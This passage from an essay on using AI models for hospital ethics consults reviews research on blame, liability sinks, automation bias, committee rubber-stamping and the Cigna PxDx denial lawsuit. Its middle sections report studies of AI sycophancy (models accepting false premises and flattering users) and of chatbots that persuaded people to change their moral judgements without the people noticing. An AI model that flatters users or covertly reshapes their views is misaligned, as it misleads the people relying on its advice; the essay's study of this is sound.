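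In May 2026 the Paris appeals court reached a very different conclusion. It convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Each company must pay €225,000, the maximum fine, and both said they would appeal. The conviction is compatible with Elish's account, which is mostly about the blame people assign soon after an accident, but it means that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although the correction took almost seventeen years.

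Not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame, and Elish suggests several reasons. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, knew that something was wrong, and the automated controls had mostly responded as planned. About two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed "human error". It became widely known only later that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators had misjudged, and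 that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply this idea to medicine and law. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing legal liability for an AI system's recommendation while having little influence over how the system reached it. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, describes himself in the paper's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

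Usually, an algorithm makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts it or makes a different decision. NHS guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its confident output may make them doubt their own sound assessment. The rule that a human must decide therefore gives the clinician formal authority without the knowledge needed to use it well.

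English law then makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. To win a product liability claim against the software company, a patient has to identify and prove a defect, which is slow and expensive when nobody can see how the system works. Software supplied without hardware does not seem to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, so the hospital usually pays the damages, but the patient wins only if the court finds the clinician at fault.

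Some doctors already expect to be blamed. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One psychiatrist was certain that a colleague who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

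Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that make no recommendations. The diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the patient and clinician. They think clinicians could more comfortably accept liability for a decision they understood and controlled. A model for ethics advice could similarly set out the considerations on each side and the facts that nobody has yet established. Its users would then have to reach a conclusion themselves. They would still depend on the model to include the considerations that matter, but an experienced ethicist has a fair chance of noticing an omission.

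### The nearest human in the ventilation case

A pilot is closest to both the machine and the harm, but in ethics advice the person closest to the model is usually not the person closest to the harm. Suppose the committee's chair signed the recommendation in the ventilation case. The consultant was then closest to the model, the chair to the recommendation, and the treating physician to the patient's death.

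Which of them is blamed will depend on who is looking. The relative would probably start with the physician, who withdrew the ventilator and whose name appears throughout the chart. The law also makes the physician a likelier target, because the physician certainly owes the patient a duty of care and the committee's members may not. An internal review would more likely blame the consultant, who chose to use the model and typed the prompt. A journalist would probably call the chair.

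Blaming one of these people is not enough to make that person a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. In the original version of the case, the consultant could have prevented the error by describing the search for relatives accurately, and had much more than four minutes to do it, so blaming the consultant for that mistake is fair. It would be unfair for the hospital to blame the consultant for the whole outcome and ignore the members who never asked about the search, or the managers who allowed twenty minutes for each consult.

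The label fits the hidden-leaning case much better, because there the error came from the model's unnoticed tendency and not from anything the consultant wrote. If the hospital disciplined the consultant for relying too heavily on AI but kept using the same product, the consultant would be a moral crumple zone in the full sense. So would a physician who was required by hospital policy to follow the model's advice, but not one who could have sent the case back to the committee and chose not to.

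Bad ethics advice rarely makes the news, and any harm tends to emerge slowly, as it did with the Therac-25, which gives investigators time to look beyond the nearest person. But the Therac-25's patients had injuries that pointed to the machine. A family that receives a well-argued recommendation has no comparable clue. If the hospital doesn't say that a model helped write it, nobody outside will think to investigate the model, and the people who signed the recommendation would take the blame for the model's part in it.

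### Sharing blame with an AI teammate

Elish chose her accidents because they illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Experiments can at least test whether people blame a human more because a machine was involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with online participants. In every scenario, an employee processed bank loans in a team of two, with either a human colleague or an AI system. Participants read that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, but they weren't told which member had caused it. They then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, where 100 gave all of it to the employee and 50 meant an equal split.

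| Study | Whose responsibility participants rated | The team's mistake | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Another employee's | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Another employee's | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
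| 4 (601 people) | Another employee's | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The employee's share was higher with an AI partner every time. (Nyilasy and colleagues give the largest gap as 14.17 points, but the averages in their text differ by 13.17, which fits their pooled result better.) Participants did this even when judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. The seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference.

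Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each team member seemed to act. Participants in Study 2 thought the employee had much more autonomy than the AI, and in the statistical model this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI partner raised the employee's share. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the result, nor did feeling threatened by the AI. The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted the second answer to match the first.

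Whether these participants were unfair to the employee depends on how responsibility should have been divided. Nyilasy and colleagues think it should have been split evenly, because the scenarios gave no reason to single anyone out. But most philosophers who have considered the question believe that a model cannot be responsible for anything. If they are right, an even split wrongly gives the model half of the responsibility. Participants in Study 1 who had an AI partner would then have blamed the AI too much, because they gave it slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves.

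The slider also let participants divide blame only between the machine and its operator. They could not blame the company that built the system or the manager who bought it, and Elish argues that the company and the manager escape blame when the operator takes it. The experiments therefore show that people shift blame from a machine to the person working with it, which is only part of what a moral crumple zone requires. The evidence is also limited because all four experiments used short imaginary scenarios from banking, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analyses beforehand.

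### Following bad advice for real money

People may say that someone is responsible yet be unwilling to punish them, so Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested punishment with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting scheme. Most first read short advice, written by either another participant or GPT-4, urging one option or the other. A representative sample of 633 American adults then judged these decisions. Evaluators could spend up to 20 points per decision to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

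On average, evaluators spent 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice that followed no advice. They spent 4.34 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice and 6.12 when the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. The source of the advice made almost no difference. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.33 points if it came from the AI and 4.35 if it came from a person, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most about a third of a point.

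Following a machine's bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, as following human advice did. This is evidence against a simple version of the crumple-zone thesis. If people blamed the nearest human for a machine's failure, the machine's advice should have been a poor excuse. When Leib and colleagues asked evaluators to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's), selfish choices scored 37.8 after human advice and 35.7 after AI advice. People who followed the AI therefore seemed slightly more responsible, which fits the thesis, but the analysis was exploratory and evaluators did not punish them any more.

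The design may have hidden some of the effect of the advice's source. Evaluators never read the advice and could punish only the decision-maker, so they had little reason to think about who the adviser was. The decision-makers also gained from the selfish choice, whereas a physician who follows a recommendation to withdraw ventilation normally gains nothing. People might excuse that physician more readily than someone who took advice to keep the money.

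Perhaps the results differ from those on bank lending because the AI had a different role. Nyilasy and colleagues described it as a teammate that shared the work, while here it only advised and a person clearly made the choice. Both roles exist in a hospital that uses a model for ethics advice. A consultant who drafts with the model is much like the loan officer. A physician who reads the finished recommendation and acts on it is more like the person choosing between two payments. If this explanation is right, using a model would increase the consultant's share of the blame more than the physician's, though this is a guess from two settings that have little to do with hospitals.

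### When jurors can no longer blame the machine

Courts cannot hold a model liable, so jurors who think it was at fault have to decide what to do with that part of the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 American mock jurors recruited online. Each juror considered two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deleted important business files. In another, a user passed on a chatbot's weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who came to harm. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

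Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The AI received some blame in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts, counting each juror's answer to each case as a separate verdict. Jurors blamed the AI least often in the weight-loss case, the closest of the four to medicine, where fewer than 10% of verdicts did so.

How often blame moved to the wrong person depends on who should have received it. Three jurors first gave the same verdict on one case: 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, one juror moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and reduced the deployer's to 30%.

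If a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, only the juror who gave the deployer the entire 15% assigned blame correctly. By that standard, 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) wrongly shifted blame to the user or the victim. The user alone received more blame in 31 of them, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. If proportional increases are acceptable, only the juror who reduced the deployer's share wrongly shifted blame. By that standard, 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) did so, excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault and there were no other shares to increase.

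The 73% figure depends on a moral view about deployers that many people would dispute, and Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to it. The 27% is better evidence that jurors who lose one target look for another person to blame, but it represents only about 7% of all usable verdicts, because most of them put no blame on the AI. No comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing the legal rule in between, so some of the shift may be the inconsistency expected when people answer the same question twice.

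From Elish's account, we would expect blame to move to users, but here some of it also moved to victims. In the ventilation case, somebody could say that the patient should have left written instructions, or that the relative should have stayed in touch. Under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, a victim who bears even a small share of the blame recovers no damages.

Earlier research does not settle whether people blame machines less than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite one driving experiment in which participants blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, and another in which participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

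### Clinicians who follow or override an AI

None of the three main experiments, on lending, selfish choices and mock verdicts, tests an ethics committee or involves a clinician. Research on medical malpractice comes closer, and it concentrates on whether the human agreed with the machine, which the other experiments mostly leave out.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and her physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli,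 Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than lay jurors.

| Recommendation and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
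| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants in all four samples judged physicians who rejected a standard recommendation to be the least reasonable. Following the AI gave physicians some protection when it recommended ordinary care. When it recommended something unusual, they gained little or nothing by refusing. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in the earlier experiment and 0.71 in the later one. The question had also changed slightly, so attitudes may have shifted less than this suggests.

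Participants may have blamed physicians for rejecting better advice rather than for disobeying the AI. The treatment always caused harm, so a physician who accepted the AI's advice shared its error, while one who rejected it overrode advice that would have been better for the patient. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this. It is natural to be more critical of someone who saw the better answer and dismissed it.

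Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in radiology. In their study, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company with a commercial interest in AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed if an AI had detected it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Bernstein warns that a radiologist could be worse off with AI than without it.

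The proportion of participants who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, however, when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. A jury that knows how often a system raises false alarms can understand why a careful person might ignore one. Ethics advice has no such error rate, so a consultant who overrode the model would have to defend the decision without being able to show how often the model was wrong.

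How the radiologist worked also affected blame. In a later study by the same group, which Penn State describes as a test of ways to fit AI into a clinician's work, mock jurors considered another missed diagnosis. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that three-quarters of them faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53% faulted one who had read it twice. This may encourage committees that consider a case separately from the model. But AJMC (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the problem, and that mock trials may not predict the outcomes of real ones.

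Together with the experiment on selfish choices, these studies suggest that blame depends heavily on whether someone followed the advice, and less on whether it came from a machine. This makes Elish's thesis more conditional. People may feel some sympathy for a human who follows a machine's wrong advice, but very little for one who overrides advice that turns out to be right.

Suppose the model in the ventilation case had advised waiting another two weeks, and the committee had overruled it for good reasons. Once the relative appeared, the members would probably look worse than if they had followed a draft that recommended withdrawal, even if they had thought much harder about the patient. In most ethics cases nobody learns which answer was better, so this penalty should be rare. But the cases in which new evidence emerges are also the ones most likely to lead to a complaint or a lawsuit,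 and members who know this have a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with the model.

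## How review turns into rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is formally approving an analysis without an examination that could have led to its rejection. It doesn't require laziness, and in the ventilation case five conscientious people could do it in twenty minutes. Committee members have one reason to agree with a model's draft if they expect more blame for overruling the model than for following it, but most of the other reasons are more ordinary.

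### From draft to approval

The evening before the members meet, the consultant sends them a two-page draft that weighs the burdens of ventilation against the chance of recovery and recommends withdrawal. Because the members read it before they have formed a view, they start from its version of the case and mostly ask whether the argument holds together, which it does. A well-argued draft used to be some evidence that its writer had thought carefully about the case, but a model can write one from a careless summary.

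Some doctors have noticed this effect in themselves. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training as general practitioners, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Seven mentioned the danger of adopting plausible answers uncritically, and three said an answer had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so. One trainee said the answers are already "very elaborate" when they appear, so people question them less.

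The draft also narrows the discussion by comparing only two options, withdrawing ventilation and continuing it indefinitely. It leaves out waiting two weeks while a social worker looks for relatives. Any member could suggest this, but only if it occurs to them.

Checking also takes more work than agreeing. A member who doubts that the patient has no relatives has to open the chart, ring the social worker and probably ask for a second meeting, while the intensive care unit waits for an answer. Usually the check will turn up nothing, and colleagues will remember the delay. Members can also easily believe that somebody else has already checked. The nurse assumes that the consultant asked about family, the consultant assumes that the admissions staff did, and the lawyer assumes that the doctors know their own patient.

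Psychologists call part of this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than those without one. They made *omission errors*, missing events that the aid failed to flag, and *commission errors*, following its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

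A committee makes an omission error if nobody asks about relatives because the draft doesn't mention them. It makes a commission error if it approves withdrawal on the grounds that the patient has no family, even though a nurse's note in the chart names a sister. Committee members are in a worse position than the people in the flight simulator, who had the correct readings in front of them. To get the equivalent information, someone on the committee has to open the chart or call the social worker.

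### When the consultant's own view comes back

Nine of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed used AI to check an assessment they had already made, which is a good habit if the check is independent. Suppose a consultant gets a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and so does a colleague who looks into each case separately. Both will be right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both will be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they will be right in about 84% of cases (49/58). If the colleague only repeats the consultant's answer, they will always agree but be right only 70% of the time, and the consultant would probably find the agreement just as reassuring.

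Language models often behave more like the second colleague. They tend to agree with, flatter or validate users too much, which researchers call *sycophancy*. This comes partly from training on users' preferences, because people tend to like answers that support them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments on the effects, with 1,604 participants in all. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, including real conflicts from their own lives, became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. An ethics consultant is not usually a party to the dispute, but one who has already clashed with a family would be in much the same position.

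A model can repeat a consultant's opinion back even if the consultant never stated it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies the ways models endorse what users say, and two of them closely fit ethics consults. In *false-premise adoption*, the model accepts a hidden assumption without pointing it out. In *building on loaded characterizations*, it accepts a one-sided account of absent people. The phrase "no known relatives" in the consultant's prompt is a hidden assumption, and in most consults the patient and the family are absent when somebody types the prompt.

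This classification excludes text that a model writes on the user's behalf. So if the consultant asks for a recommendation written in the committee's name, the result would not count as sycophantic, even if it repeated all of the consultant's assumptions. A vendor could truthfully report that its product scored well on a sycophancy test that didn't cover the product's main use.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on stories, changing the narration and the way it asked for a verdict while keeping the moral conflict in each story the same. The models' judgements mostly withstood superficial changes but were highly sensitive to changes in point of view. A request for an ethics consult also has a point of view, usually that of the staff who want a decision.

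People defer to their colleagues too, but perhaps less than models do. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes research on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Human commenters often said they had, while models of the GPT-4 class tended to be supportive and gloss over the wrongdoing. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may do better. One of the German trainees said that if a question is leading, the AI tries to give "the most suitable answer and not necessarily the right one". When a model defers to a consultant in this way, the committee may count their agreement as two separate opinions.

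### How moral advice changes people's judgements

Automation bias first became a concern in cockpits, where a reading is either right or wrong. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people are harder to sway on moral questions. Two weeks after the first public version of ChatGPT was released, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of its answers were in favour and some against.

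They then gave each of their American participants one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, a person can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The advice shifted participants' judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether participants believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human "moral advisor".

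Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Some of them must have been wrong, because the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. They were more realistic about the other participants, thinking that only 67% would have made the same judgement without advice. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly remembered both who had advised them and what the advice was. The result therefore applies to attentive readers, who ought to be best able to resist the advice.

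*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found limits to the effect in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, but some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both expert and AI advice more, regardless of how much they trusted AI. A committee that asks for advice on a frightening case is likely to include some people with this fear.

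Mitsuyama and colleagues' reruns showed that the inconsistency that worried Krügel and colleagues is less of a problem now. But consistent advice could have a larger effect overall, because a model with a steady leaning pushes all its users in the same direction instead of pushing some one way and some the other.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured how far such a leaning can sway people. They set up one chatbot to argue from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and another from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall well-being. In their first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, exchanging two or three messages about each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time,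 alone.

Lyu and colleagues used a method that estimates a person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological leaning and 0.98 in their utilitarian leaning, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

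Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their last answers. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to participants' views on political and social policies, which offers some support for the conclusion.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result from 53 people, who each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and four with a neutral one. Only the persuasive chatbot changed their judgements, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice that it was trying to persuade them, and rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Their views on punishment did not change. The growth over time is odd and, with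 so few participants, may not hold up, but the result is further evidence that people don't quickly return to their old opinions.

In both experiments, researchers deliberately gave the chatbot a position to argue, which most hospitals would not do. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Experiments on moral advice have not kept up with newer models, though there is little reason to think that people find better-written arguments easier to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes real conversations and describes users who repeatedly asked a model whether their lifestyle choices were acceptable and adopted its moral language as their own. This shows that such deference happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, and these users were asking about their own lives rather than a patient's.

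Reviewers could record a *first judgement*, their own view of the case, before seeing the model's output, but these lasting effects make that only a partial safeguard. It would keep the draft for the current patient from influencing their judgement, but it would do less about the influence of the forty drafts they had read from the same model over the past year.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that users ask the chatbot for alternative arguments. This could help in the case with the hidden leaning, but not in the original case, where a second argument would start from the same inaccurate summary.

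### What reviewers feel responsible for

People may check less carefully if they no longer feel that the outcome depends on them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather. After each video, the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever the participant did, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

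Only the people left with a single action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two choices felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about the situation. They could reject the action but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, perhaps because rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

A committee that receives one recommendation and votes to approve or reject it is in a similar position to the group with a single action, because rejecting the draft doesn't by itself provide another plan for the patient. On this evidence, adding a second option would restore members' sense of responsibility, but Faas and colleagues warn designers against *pseudo-choices*, options included only to give the user something to choose. If the right answer is to wait and a draft offers only withdrawal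 today or ventilation for ever, members may still feel entirely responsible for their choice, so that feeling is weak evidence that they had a real one.

The group with one action was also the fastest and the most accurate, so the participants who felt least responsible had the best results. That is encouraging for drone control, but it is a difficulty for anyone who values human oversight for its own sake. The group did well because the simulated AI never greyed out the correct action in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. No one can build an ethics adviser that never rules out the correct option, or could tell if they had. The participants were also amateurs with seconds to decide and nothing at stake.

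The German trainees, who were professionals, gave less straightforward answers. Eleven of the 17 told Dreher and colleagues that responsibility remains with the doctor, and the group rejected "the LLM said so" as a justification. They also said that a model's outside perspective could make a decision feel easier, though several saw that this relief was misleading because their responsibility had not changed. Seven worried that doctors would come to feel less responsible or would push decisions onto the AI, and five of those seven were among the eleven who said responsibility remains with the doctor.

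These doctors knew the rule but expected to feel differently. Some were speculating about doctors in general, and a few already knew the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common the relief is or whether it makes anyone less careful. But the interviews suggest that reminding a committee that it is still responsible would tell its members something they already believe.

General practitioners often work alone, and one trainee called them "lone wolves" who are more tempted to accept an answer when no colleague is nearby. A hospital committee should be safer because its members meet together.

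### Whether five reviewers are safer than one

The classic reason for doubt is an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, published in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until a recorded voice made it seem that one of them was having a seizure. Among participants who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought there were four others. Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act because others could. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were visibly distressed rather than indifferent.

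The participants could not tell what the other listeners were doing. In the largest group, each participant was one of five supposed listeners, and the committee in the ventilation case also had five members. Committee members can see each other's votes, but they can't see whether anyone opened the chart.

People put less effort into routine tasks, such as reviewing a document, when they work in groups. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed through group software. Diffusion of responsibility helped to explain why people in larger and more scattered teams contributed less. Committees that review drafts by email would closely resemble these teams.

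In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow it when other information contradicted it. Training people about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first. This is discouraging for ethics committees, because overlooking a relative whom a draft leaves out is an error of the first kind.

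The partner can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to search images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects late in the task. People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched nearly all of each board, took their time and said they had made an effort. The people with a robot partner seem to have noticed less despite looking just as much, so a long meeting does not show that a committee examined the draft.

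Loafing may get worse as models improve. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that people are more likely to loaf when they follow a partner who performs well. Earlier experiments found no loafing after a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner can make people work harder. Position in the sequence may matter too, because the first inspector knows that somebody else will see the work and the last inspector lacks that reason to try. A committee that reviews a strong model's draft goes last and follows a good performer.

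A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on members checking separately. Suppose that each of five reviewers catches 60% of flawed drafts, and so misses 40%. If they work independently, a flawed draft gets through only when all five miss it:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.010, or about 1%

Now suppose that in half of the cases they all rely on one another and nobody checks. Every flawed draft gets through in that half, and about 1% get through in the other:

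(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.010) = 0.505, or about 50.5%

One reviewer who always checked would miss 40%, so this committee does worse than any of its members would alone. Adding people hardly helps. Ten reviewers still miss 50%, because the extra five also rely on everyone else.

The hospital could easily underestimate the problem. If it tested the members one at a time, it would find that each catches 30% of flawed drafts, because each checks half of them and catches 60% of those. If it then assumed that the five members miss flaws independently, it would multiply their chances of missing one (0.7 each) and expect about 17% of flawed drafts to get through. The real figure is three times as high, because the members all fail to check the same cases.

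Nobody has measured the true numbers for ethics committees. The example understates their ability to catch errors because it treats reviewers as interchangeable, while real committees mix professions on purpose. A chaplain or a social worker may ask about family out of habit, whatever the draft contains, and one such person would restore much of the protection. The example also overstates that ability by assuming that a member who checks the draft has something to check it against. Five people who each studied the consultant's summary carefully would all still believe that the patient had no relatives.

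### Cigna's bulk denials

No court case about a rubber-stamped ethics recommendation appears to exist, but a similar dispute in health insurance is well documented. It began when the insurer Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden's doctor had ordered. One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the denial letter. Van Terheyden, himself a physician, found the wording vague and suspected that she had not looked closely at his case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported from internal records that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

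Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. According to Rucker and colleagues, Cigna's system let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that its PxDx process complied with the rules because medical directors approved or denied the claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its March 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna could not read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director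 pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

The word "allegedly" matters because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Drozd let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for the denied benefits themselves because, as Courthouse News explains, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also removed three plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx after Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the process on them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had broken federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm."

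No court has yet found that Cigna broke the law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, two named plaintiffs remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed to ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider class of patients, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

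Unlike Cigna's reviewers, ethics committees handle a few cases a month rather than thousands a day, they meet to discuss them, and nobody saves money each time they approve a draft (although a hospital may save a good deal when treatment stops). Unlike a language model, PxDx applied fixed criteria and wrote no arguments. The ruling interprets particular insurance plans and a California statute on medical necessity, so it doesn't bind a committee. But where a statute or hospital policy similarly requires a committee to review a decision, a relative's lawyer could argue that approving an unexamined draft doesn't meet that requirement.

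The vague wording made van Terheyden suspicious. A language model would have written him a clear, specific letter that mentioned his bones and his vitamin D, and he might have believed that somebody had read his file.

### Time for the hard cases

Supporters of AI drafting rightly point out that committees are already short of time and that human review without a model can be careless too. If a model writes sound first drafts for routine cases, the consultant can spend the time saved on patients who need it.

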